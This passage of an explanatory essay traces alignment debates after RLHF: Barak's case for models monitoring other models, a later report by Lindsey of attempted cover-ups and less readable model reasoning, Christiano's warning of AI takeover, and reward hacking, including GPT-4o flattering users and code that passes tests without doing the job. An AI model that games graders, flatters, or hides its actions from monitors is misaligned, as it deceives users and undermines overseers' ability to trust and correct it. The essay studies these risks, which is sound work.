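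His explanation was that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding with each other, so developers could use some models to monitor others. If he is right, alignment has kept improving past the point where Paul Christiano thought training on human judgments might fail. But scalable oversight would share the credit with RLHF.

Barak's argument depends on the monitoring models being trustworthy. He accepted this, and warned that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand a good deal about their own situation. Nine months later, Lindsey described attempted cover-ups and less readable reasoning. That account makes it less safe to assume that the trend has continued, though it doesn't show that Barak was wrong about the models of early 2026.

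Barak also rejected the idea that alignment was already good enough to hand the rest of the work to AI. He wanted ways to use much more computing power to make models honest and obedient, tested through many rounds of experiments, and did not think the field was missing one clever idea. These are engineering methods, but he works on the problem because he thinks alignment is not keeping up with the stakes.

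### Christiano's warning

Christiano has since become much more worried about how soon the methods that followed RLHF will be needed. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened his November 2026 lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

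GPT-4o is a mild example of the same problem, since it earned users' approval by flattering them. Replacing human approval with an automatic check, as DeepSeek did for mathematics, removes the reward for flattery but still rewards any output that passes the check. For a simple sum, that output is the right answer, but for a long programming task it may be code that passes the tests without doing the job.

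Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of his views in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Product teams have good reasons to do both, because customers don't want code that only appears to work. For superintelligence, however, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all fail for the same reason.

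He hopes AI systems will work out a solution while they rapidly improve themselves. The researchers who began with RLHF had planned to have such methods ready before anyone needed them.
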